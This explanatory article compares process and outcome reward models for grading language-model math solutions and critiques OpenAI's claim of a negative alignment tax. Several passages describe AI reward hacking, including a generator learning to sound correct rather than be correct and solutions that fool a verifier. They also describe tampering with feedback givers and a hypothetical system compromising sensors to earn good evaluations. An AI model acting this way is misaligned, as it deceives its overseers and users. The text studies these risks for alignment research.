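# Alignment benefits claimed for process reward models in mathematical reasoning

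## Supervising answers and supervising steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that estimates whether each step of a written solution, usually to a mathematical problem, is correct. Researchers use PRMs to grade solutions written by language models, the systems behind chatbots. The older method grades only the final answer. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two methods on school and competition mathematics, and the OpenAI group concluded that grading the steps was safer and better at finding correct answers. How widely that conclusion applies depends a good deal on whether researchers use the grades to train a language model or only to select its better solutions.

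### How a language model writes out a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one and adds it to the text the model uses for its next prediction. Because the draw is usually random, the same model can write different solutions to the same problem. All the methods below that compare many solutions rely on this variation.

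The model can answer a problem without showing its work. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt included a sample problem with only its answer, the model answered 27. When the sample problem also included its working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. These written steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

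Wei and colleagues also tried two variants to find out why the trace helps. In one the model printed a row of dots in place of the working, and in the other it gave the answer before the reasoning. Both did about as badly as no reasoning at all, so the model does seem to build its answer on the steps already on the page. (That is weaker than showing that the trace records everything the model computed on the way.)

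A model continues from the steps it has already written, so an early wrong step becomes part of the text it builds on. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) observed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that solutions by the models of that time quickly became unrecoverable once they went off course.

### GSM8K and MATH

The same OpenAI paper introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, each with a human-written solution in ordinary English. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver must find how many each person eats (six). The final answers are whole numbers, so a program can mark them by checking for an exact match. The paper also gave early evidence that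 writing out the steps improves accuracy. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% when fine-tuned to write full solutions, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer alone.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a much harder set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems asks how many different groups of two marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there is one all-yellow pair and six pairs of mixed colour. Each solution puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares the boxed answer with the key, treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the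 same.

For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The language models of 2021 solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the test set. The researchers extrapolated from model size and estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical.

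That forecast assumed that the methods would stay the same, but they changed. By 2025, frontier models exceeded 95% on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, according to *RIMO* (2025), which introduces a harder benchmark. Neither benchmark now does much to separate strong models. They matter here because the experiments of 2022 and 2023 used them, when models still made many errors on both.

Automatic marking depends on a correct answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found GSM8K problems whose reference answers are wrong or rest on a strained reading of the question. On one of these problems, 107 of 134 models chose the more natural reading and were marked wrong.

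### The face-mask problem

Outcome supervision trains a model with feedback that depends only on whether its final answer is correct, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of its reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two on a natural language task, using GSM8K. It includes an example solution on which the two kinds of feedback disagree.

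In the problem, a man named Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model began sensibly, multiplying three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. It then wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", added that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the answer 12.

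The final answer, twelve, is correct because the second step happens to use the arithmetic the problem needs. Under outcome supervision, the solution earns full credit, and training on it makes the model more likely to write that way again. A person supervising the process would accept the first step but reject the second, because it makes no sense to say that someone goes out six face masks or that a day contains two days.

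Uesato and colleagues describe the example as "lemon-picked", meaning that they deliberately looked for a bad one. It came from a model they had trained only on whether its final answers were correct. To see how often this happens without that training, Wei and colleagues read 50 random GSM8K solutions in which a model they had only prompted reached the correct answer. Two of the 50 used faulty reasoning. The sample is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that in grade-school arithmetic a correct answer is decent evidence of correct working, at least when the model hasn't been trained on final answers.

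Nonsensical reasoning behind a correct answer hardly matters to someone who wants only the number, but it matters to a pupil trying to learn from the explanation, and checking the answer doesn't reveal it. A teacher can automatically discard every solution with a wrong answer, but has to read the remaining solutions to find the bad ones. Uesato and colleagues therefore measured two kinds of error separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems on which the final answer is wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one wrong step. The face-mask solution counts toward trace error but not final-answer error. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmark scores also miss such errors, because a test that checks only final answers can give a model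 full credit for a result it reached by bad reasoning.

Process supervision also requires more human work than outcome supervision, but it gives the learner more information. Final answers are easy to check once an answer key exists. The DeepMind group counted one to four tokens of human-supplied text per question for outcome supervision on GSM8K, and hundreds for supervision with full worked solutions. In 2022 and 2023, judging a model's own steps meant paying people to read them, as OpenAI did to build PRM800K, its dataset of step labels for MATH solutions. Process supervision shows where a wrong solution went wrong, whereas a learner told only that a ten-step solution is incorrect must work out which step was at fault, a difficulty researchers call credit assignment.

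### Reward models

A language model produces more solutions during training than people can read. Researchers therefore collect a limited number of labels and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label a new solution would get. The reward model outputs a score. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a solution reaches the correct final answer. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. In symbols, for a problem $x$ and a solution with steps $z_1, \ldots, z_T$, a PRM estimates the probability

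$$q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_t)$$

for every step $t$ in turn. To rank whole solutions one needs a single number for each, and the OpenAI group got it by multiplying the step probabilities together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a PRM gave the opening step of the face-mask solution a probability of 0.98 and the next one 0.05. The solution as a whole would score 0.049 and would lose to almost any sensible rival. An ORM that predicted the outcome perfectly would give the same solution a score of 1.

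The ORM came first. Cobbe and colleagues built one for GSM8K in 2021 and called it a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator, labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier on the labeled solutions. They noted that this procedure labels a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

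Both kinds of reward model are approximations. Persuasive text is unlikely to sway a program that compares an answer with a key, but a PRM learns its standards from a finite set of examples, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can be biased, poorly calibrated and exploitable.

### Selecting solutions and training the generator

A reward model can be used to choose among a generator's solutions at inference time or to supply the reward during the generator's training. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers both uses.

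The usual way to choose is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A generator that solves a problem only one time in 20 has about a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of producing at least one correct solution in 100 independent tries, but the reward model must still score a correct solution highest. With 100 samples per problem and a verifier to rank them, the 6-billion-parameter model of Cobbe and colleagues slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution.

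Majority voting selects an answer without a reward model by sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reasoned that correct solutions must reach the same answer however they proceed, whereas mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no labels and no further training. Later experiments therefore use it as the baseline, since a reward model that cannot beat it does not justify the labels needed for training. Voting fails when one particular wrong answer is more common than the correct one, and it does not assess the reasoning behind the answer it selects.

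In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the generator's solutions, and an algorithm uses the scores as rewards, adjusting the generator's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring solutions more likely. The DeepMind group used a simple version called expert iteration. In the variant with an ORM, they sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, kept the one with the highest score, fine-tuned the generator on the kept solutions, and repeated the cycle. In the variant with a PRM, they sampled 96 candidates for the next step, kept the best, and continued step by step until the solution was complete. A third variant used no reward model and kept solutions whose final answer matched the answer key. A generator trained this way produced the face-mask solution.

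Best-of-N and expert iteration with an ORM both sample solutions, score them and select the best. Best-of-N stops there and leaves the generator unchanged, whereas expert iteration, a form of reinforcement learning, also updates the generator. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise describes best-of-N as a sampling method that does not change the underlying model.

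OpenAI's 2023 experiments applied process supervision to the reward model, although the term sounds like something done to the model that reasons. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used one fixed generator at each model size, did not try to improve it with reinforcement learning, and judged each reward model by how often the solution it ranked highest had the correct final answer. Such an experiment can show that a PRM recognises good solutions, but not that a generator trained against the PRM would reason better or more honestly, because no generator was trained that way.

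A reward model that works well for best-of-N may not work well for reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one.

The risks also differ. A fixed generator cannot learn to produce solutions that the reward model scores highly, but it can still produce one that fools the reward model by chance. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then began to fall, which they attributed to the growing chance of including a solution that fools the verifier. In reinforcement learning, each update makes the generator more likely to produce whatever scored well, whether or not the high score was deserved.

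### Three terms from alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want of them, and three of its terms recur in the argument over PRMs.

An alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by using a safer method, and a high tax discourages them from adopting it. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performed better.

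Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which a PRM scores plausible-looking steps higher than valid ones, and the generator learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Tampering means earning high reward by influencing the people or mechanism providing the feedback. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that is trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction and might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

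## How the step labels and the reward models were made

A PRM learns to predict the labels in its training data, so what its scores mean depends on how those labels were made. DeepMind asked people to find the first serious mistake in a solution, while OpenAI asked people to grade each step. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used no human labels. It had a language model finish each partial solution several times and based the labels on how often the model reached the right answer. Researchers call all of these models PRMs, but a Math-Shepherd score predicts a language model's success in finishing the solution rather than a person's judgment of the steps.

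### DeepMind: marking the first mistake

Uesato and colleagues used their limited annotation budget on difficult problems, choosing GSM8K training problems on which their model's most common answer was wrong. They sampled three solutions to each. An annotator saw the problem, GSM8K's reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a "major mistake", if there was one. The instructions defined a major mistake as a step that expresses incorrect information, or after which one can no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". A step could therefore count as a major mistake even if it stated nothing false.

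The researchers used this one mark to label every step. Steps before the first major mistake were labelled correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. For example, if the annotator marked the fourth step, the fifth was labelled incorrect even if its arithmetic was sound. Each label therefore shows whether the solution up to that point is free of major mistakes, rather than whether that step is right on its own.

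Finding the first major mistake in a solution takes some skill, so the researchers screened the annotators. Each candidate judged four solutions on which three of the paper's authors had agreed about that mistake, and had to get at least three right. Only 21 of 91 passed. The researchers then collected duplicate labels on a fifth of the training problems and dropped all the work of four annotators who agreed with the other annotators less than 75% of the time. They also dropped ambiguous problems. Together, these steps removed about 20% of the data, leaving 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

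On this cleaned set, annotators agreed about the first incorrect step 92% of the time, a slightly inflated figure because the researchers had filtered the annotators on the same problems. Solutions with a correct final answer, which the researchers used to measure trace error, were harder to judge. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution was correct throughout, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of these solutions were correct throughout, so two people who approved nearly everything would also have agreed most of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that errors in solutions with right answers can be subtler than the fairly clear-cut mistakes that usually lead to wrong ones.

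They had also hoped to collect a corrected version of each mistaken step, but gave up. Some annotators stuck too closely to the reference solution, even when the model had taken a different, valid approach.

### OpenAI: PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected roughly 80 times as many labels in 2023, on the harder problems of MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They filtered these from 1,085,590 raw labels by discarding quality-control items and tasks that the labeller could not complete. A version of GPT-4, trained to put each step on a separate line, wrote the solutions. To have enough training problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into the training set and kept the other 500 for testing.

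Labellers marked each step as *positive*, *neutral* or *negative*. A neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a person can verify easily. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues describe neutral somewhat differently, as a label for ambiguous cases such as a step that is subtly misleading, or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid.

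The written instructions require steps to be easier to check than the short definitions suggest. A labeller should need no more than about 30 seconds to verify a positive step. If the labeller wants pencil and paper, the step should be labelled negative even if it turns out to be true, because the generator has not explained it well enough.

A positive label doesn't mean that the approach will succeed. The instructions allow a positive label for a step that a smart person might reasonably try, even if it leads nowhere, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from such attempts. Steps that stall are labeled neutral. For example, writing out the first few powers of 2 to look for a pattern helps find the last digit of 2^10000, so those steps are positive. If the generator keeps listing powers after the pattern is clear, the extra steps are neutral.

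Because labellers judge steps in order, an omission may not show up until the end. In an example from the instructions, a solution to x² + x = 0 says that if x is not 0, dividing by x gives x + 1 = 0. That step is correct and may get a positive label. If the solution then answers x = −1, the labeller should mark the answer negative, because the solution never considered the case x = 0.

Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which DeepMind's annotators did see. Lightman and colleagues thought the answer would help labellers notice their own misunderstandings, but that a full solution might bias them towards one way of solving the problem. To select labellers, they gave every candidate the same 30 problems and required at least 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. They later mixed other problems with known labels into the work to check its quality.

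The labelling had two phases. In the first, the generator proposed several versions of the next step, the labeller graded them all, and the solution continued from an acceptable one. If every version was bad, the labeller could write a better step. This was slow because many of the alternatives were nearly the same, and some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. The first phase supplied only about 5% of the final labels.

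In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller stopped at the first negative step. The researchers worked in ten rounds. In each round, they ranked a large batch of solutions with their best PRM so far and sent the labellers mainly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had a high PRM score but an incorrect final answer. If such a solution really is wrong, the PRM has scored at least one step incorrectly, so labelling the solution should help improve the PRM. After each round, the researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels. They estimated that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

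Some of the solutions that reached the labellers were unconvincing. The PRM had already given one of them a score of about 0.01. The problem asked for the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000, which is 40,000. The generator first restated the problem and then proposed factoring both numbers into primes. The labeller marked both steps neutral, though another labeller might have counted the second as progress, since it is the right method and the line can be fuzzy, according to the instructions. In the third step the generator wrote that 200,000 = 2^5 × 10^4, but that product is 320,000. The labeller marked the step negative, graded four alternative versions of it and left the other 13 steps unlabelled. The whole task took less than five minutes.

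Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first error to limit the human work and to simplify the comparison with outcome supervision. When a solution is wrong, both kinds of feedback then show that it contains a mistake, and process supervision adds only the mistake's location. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also uses only the first error, because the meaning of a "correct" step can become ambiguous after it. If a solution mistakes 200,000 for 320,000 and then factors 320,000 correctly, the factoring is valid but doesn't help solve the problem.

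Because the second phase focused on wrong-answer solutions, few of its labels come from solutions like the face-mask example, where bad reasoning leads to a correct answer. DeepMind's training data also leaned towards problems that its model usually got wrong. A PRM trained on such data can still learn to spot a bad step before a correct answer, but it must generalise from mostly wrong-answer solutions.

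### What a positive label endorsed

OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says process supervision has an alignment benefit because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that is "endorsed by humans". Under the labelling rules, a person endorsed a step by marking it positive, which affirmed that the step was correct, was easy to check and made progress.

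In the scores they reported, Lightman and colleagues treated neutral steps as positive, so a step did not even have to make progress to count in a solution's favour. It only had to be roughly what a person would find correct, reasonable and easy to verify. If labellers used neutral for subtly misleading steps, as one of the two descriptions allows, those steps also counted in the solution's favour.

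No label concerned honesty, intent or safety. A false statement received a negative label whether it came from an arithmetic slip or from something more like an attempt to deceive, so the labels could not teach a PRM to tell the two apart. Competition mathematics also gives a model little occasion to deceive. Unlike outcome labels, though, the step labels came from people who had read the reasoning and marked the first bad step. This supports a claim about correct and checkable mathematics, but showing that people would endorse the model's aims takes a further argument.

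### From labels to a single score

To train a PRM, researchers usually start with an existing language model. They give it a problem and a solution, and train it to predict the label at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues treated the label as one more token to predict, so they could use an ordinary language-model training program. A single pass through the solution then produces a probability for every step. With two labels, the quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy loss, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives as

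$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the label of step $t$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and $r_t$ is the PRM's estimate. For a correct step, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and an estimate of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Confident mistakes add the most, and the training program adjusts the PRM's weights to reduce the total.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had too few labels to train a PRM from scratch in this way, so they started from the weights of their ORM and adjusted them slightly. The ORM had already learned from a much larger set of automatically marked solutions, so their "process-supervised" reward model was partly a product of outcome supervision.

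Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.99. The product, which Lightman and colleagues used to rank solutions, is about 0.37. One can also use the minimum, 0.40, which treats a solution as only as good as its weakest step.

The product has a straightforward interpretation if each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. It is then the probability that the whole solution contains no error:

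$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad P(\text{first error at step } j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

Gadetsky and colleagues train their model with these two formulas. In the example, there is a 56% chance that the first error is in the third step (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60), a 37% chance that there is no error, and about a 7% chance that the first error is in another step. Each of DeepMind's labels already covers all the steps so far, so the estimate after the last step applies to the whole solution without any multiplication.

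The product penalises length. Five steps at 0.98 each give about 0.90, while 20 steps at 0.98 give about 0.67. Some of that penalty is fair, because a longer solution has more places to go wrong. But a generator could also write the same argument in 20 short lines instead of five long ones, and if the PRM scores every line slightly below 1, the 20-line version gets a lower score. With the minimum, the five-step and 20-step solutions both score 0.98, but a solution with three steps at 0.40 gets the same score as a solution with only one.

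The choice made little difference to OpenAI's results. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum of the step scores, each with neutral steps counted as either positive or negative. When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 77.4% to 78.2% of the 500 test problems, depending on the variant, which is a difference of four problems. The product with neutral steps counted as positive did best, and they used it for their other results.

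Researchers can also combine a reward model with majority voting. Uesato and colleagues added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer, chose the answer with the highest total, and showed its best-scoring solution. Three solutions that answer 12 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 would beat a lone solution that answers 14 with a score of 0.9. The method lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with taking the highest-scoring solution, but it works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

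### Math-Shepherd: labels without people

Wang, Li and colleagues (December 2023) wanted to avoid the cost of human labels, so they borrowed an idea from game-playing programs, which can judge a position by playing the game out many times and counting the wins. A second language model, called the completer, writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and a program compares their final answers with the answer key. Labels made this way are called Monte Carlo labels, after the general practice of estimating a quantity by random sampling.

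Suppose that the completer writes eight continuations from the third step of a solution and three of them reach the correct answer. The *soft* label is the proportion, 3/8 or 0.375. The *hard* label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds, so here it is 1. If all eight fail, both labels are 0. For $N$ continuations with final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_N$ and a correct answer $a^*$,

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*), \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\,\mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

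where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the answers match and 0 when they don't. A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations, which takes a lot of computing but no human time beyond the making of the answer key.

Wang, Li and colleagues sampled 15 solutions to each training problem from each of several 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. After removing duplicates, they had about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, a specialised mathematics model called LLemma-7B, wrote eight continuations per step. They trained the PRM on hard labels so that they could use an ordinary language-model training program, with one token for "has potential" and another for "no potential", names that describe the labels better than "correct" and "incorrect" would.

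To check the labels, Wang, Li and colleagues judged 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with the human judgements 86% of the time when a 70-billion-parameter completer wrote four continuations. That is encouraging, but GSM8K is the easier of the two benchmarks, and this completer was much larger than the one that produced the training data. The hard labels became less accurate with more continuations, which the team attributed to false positives. This is plausible because a step gets a hard label of 1 if any continuation succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, that step will be labelled 1 about 34% of the time with four continuations and about 57% of the time with eight.

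When the PRM chose among 256 candidate solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model, its choice was correct on 93.2% of GSM8K problems, compared with 91.8% for an ORM and 88.0% for majority voting. On 500 MATH problems, the PRM scored 44.5%, the ORM 40.4% and majority voting 39.4%. The PRM's lead over the ORM on MATH was smaller when DeepSeek-67B generated the candidates, at 47.0% to 45.3%.

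Wang, Li and colleagues also trained generators against the step scores, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the generator. The generator receives one reward at the end of a solution with an ORM, and one at the end of every step in the step-by-step version. The table gives the accuracy of a single solution, with the generator choosing the most probable token each time.

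| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.9% | 28.6% | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct solutions | 79.0% | 29.9% | 68.5% | 19.9% |
| PPO with an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| PPO with Math-Shepherd step scores | 84.1% | 33.0% | 73.2% | 21.6% |

Reinforcement learning with step scores raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model achieved about three-fifths of each gain. The step scores added the remaining 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH, which is a fairer measure of their contribution than the full gain.

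After this training, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the improved generator's solutions. On MATH, majority voting over 256 solutions from the trained Mistral-7B reached 42.3%, while picking the solution with the highest PRM score reached 41.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues think the original PRM was no longer good enough for the stronger generator. Voting weighted by the PRM's scores did best, at 43.5%.

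These results support step-level rewards, but they are not evidence for human approval of reasoning, because no person had judged any of the steps in the PRM's training data.

### Correct steps and promising steps

A Monte Carlo label estimates how likely the completer is to succeed from a given point, which can differ greatly from whether the step is sound. In the face-mask solution, the model had reached 12 by the end of its nonsensical second step, so nearly any completer would give 12 as the final answer. All eight continuations would probably match the key, and the step would get a label of 1, because the labelling process checks only final answers.

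In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction in reinforcement learning terms. A PRM judges whether the current step is correct, while a *value model* predicts future success. They write that training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels brings the principles of a value model into it. DeepMind's ORM was already close to a value model, because Uesato and colleagues trained it to predict, after every step, whether the solution would end in the correct answer. A Math-Shepherd PRM estimates much the same thing from better data, since it learns from several continuations of each step, while the ORM learned from only one.

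The two quantities can differ in either direction, as Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* when they compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones. A completer may fail to solve a hard problem even from a correct step, and then the label puts the first error too early. This happened mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. The completer may also correct a mistake and reach the right answer, and then the label puts the error too late or misses it. A stronger completer helps with the first problem but can worsen the second, and one that could recover from any mistake would give every step a label of 1.

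Ding and colleagues partly correct for difficulty by dividing the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate from the start of the problem, and capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem 25% of the time from the start and still 25% after a step, the step hasn't lowered the chance of success, and its label rises from 0.25 to 1.

Chance adds further noise, since repeating the same sampling could give a different count of successes (*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, 2026). If the true success rate is one half, eight continuations will produce a soft label of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 about 29% of the time.

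The difference also affects how one should combine the step scores. A correct solution to a hard problem might have success rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 after its four steps. The rates rise because less work remains after each step, and no step is wrong. Yet the product is 0.12 and the minimum is 0.3, so both methods give the solution a low score because the problem is hard. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels should be used with the last score, which already takes the whole solution into account. In their best-of-8 tests, the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for such PRMs, but worse for PRMs trained on human labels or on another model's judgements of the steps.

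Monte Carlo labels remain common, although Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on them were worse at locating errors than one trained on PRM800K. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* divides current practice into human labelling, automatic labelling and mixtures of the two. Some recent methods combine different automatic labels. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a large language model to check every step of 860,000 solutions, and kept only the solutions, about 40%, for which the model's judgment matched the Monte Carlo labels on where the error was.

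In 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM using neither human labels nor an answer key. They took the solutions in PRM800K, discarded OpenAI's labels, and trained on the probability that an existing language model would put a plus or a minus sign after each step. They note that researchers use "PRM" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of success. A claim that people have endorsed a model's reasoning requires labels from people who read that reasoning, and many models now called PRMs have no such labels.

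## The claim of a negative alignment tax and the doubts about it

People who had read the model's reasoning provided the labels in PRM800K, and OpenAI drew a conclusion about safety from them. Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision and also performs better, so competition between developers could spread the safer method. Their experiments tested the performance claim, while the safety claim rests mostly on argument about how step rewards would affect a model trained on them.

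### OpenAI's argument

Lightman and colleagues expect process supervision to produce more interpretable reasoning, because it encourages a model to follow a process that people endorse. They also call it "inherently safer", because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought. Outcome supervision rewards results, which are only a proxy for good behaviour. They warn that, in the worst case, a model could learn to exploit that proxy and become misaligned, pursuing something its developers do not want.

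For the phrase "inherently safer", *Let's Verify Step by Step* cites *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay that makes the safety case at more length. Its authors, Stuhlmüller and Byun, worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. People trust some things because they understand how they work, without having seen results from similar cases. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and would unfold according to a well-understood plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems that earn trust in the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, such a system might search for papers, check whether each one reports a randomised trial on similar people, discard those that don't, and summarise the rest. A person can check each step without knowing the right answer in advance. That is useful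 for a question such as what a policy will do over 30 years, when nobody can wait for the outcome before training the system.

A system trained on outcomes learns whatever earns a good evaluation. If compromising sensors or corrupting institutions is an easier way to earn one, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that systems will eventually do so as they become more capable.

The evidence on performance comes from OpenAI's 500 test problems, on which the PRM's 78.2% compares with 72.4% for the ORM. If the tax is the score under the less safe method minus the score under the safer one, then

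$$\text{tax} = \text{score}_{\text{outcome}} - \text{score}_{\text{process}} = 72.4 - 78.2 = -5.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

or 29 problems in the PRM's favour. The whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In competition mathematics, process supervision performs better than outcome supervision.
2. Process supervision is also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people approve of and not just a result that a model might reach by bad means.
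3. Developers are under pressure to deploy the most capable model, so a safety method that costs performance may go unused, while one that improves performance should spread.
4. Developers may therefore adopt process supervision for its performance, and their models would be safer as a side-effect.

Many safety researchers share the third premise, that developers are more likely to use a safety technique with a low tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), for example, makes the same assumption but counts implementation complexity as part of the tax. The figure of −5.8 excludes that complexity, even though the step labels took much more human work than an answer key.

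Lightman and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how broadly their results would generalise beyond mathematics. In its announcement, OpenAI called the alignment tax negative "at least in the math domain" and said the method might offer "the best of both worlds" if the results generalised. Some later accounts left out the restriction to mathematics. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on AI governance, mentions recent research suggesting that process supervision could be more effective "at aligning AI".

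Others doubted from the start that the result would hold outside the experiments. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told CNBC on the day of the announcement that he doubted the work alone would do much about misinformation and incorrect results in real use. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute pointed out that OpenAI had released the step labels but not basic details of the data behind GPT-4, the model the experiments relied on.

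### Two reward models and one generator

An alignment tax usually compares a model that has had some safety training with one that hasn't. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it by giving one model the same general tests twice, before and after safety training, and subtracting the later score from the earlier one:

$$\text{tax} = \text{score}_{\text{before}} - \text{score}_{\text{after}}$$

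The tax is positive if safety training lowers the score.

OpenAI's subtraction looks similar, but both of its reward models chose among solutions from the same fixed generator, so neither score belongs to a safer generator. Using that generator in both places in the formula gives a tax of zero.

This is a serious gap, because the safety argument is about what a model learns. If the generator isn't trained on step rewards, they can't encourage it to follow an endorsed process. It also can't learn to exploit outcome rewards it never receives, so the danger that Lightman and colleagues associate with outcome supervision was missing from the outcome-supervised half of their experiment. The conclusion needs both premises to be true of the same use of the method, but the first is about choosing between finished solutions and the second is mainly about training the model that writes them.

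One could reply that a person would use the generator and the reward model together. The 5.8 points are then a real gain in performance, and safety may improve too, since the user sees a solution in which the PRM scored every step highly. That seems plausible to me for a maths tutor, for example, but the researchers graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they did not measure any gain in safety.

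OpenAI's announcement opens by saying that the company trained a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning", but in the paper Lightman and colleagues leave training the generator as a natural next step. In Fortune (2023), the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had trained a language model with human feedback on each logical step, which is a reasonable reading of the announcement but not what the researchers did.

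### What "aligned" means in a maths problem

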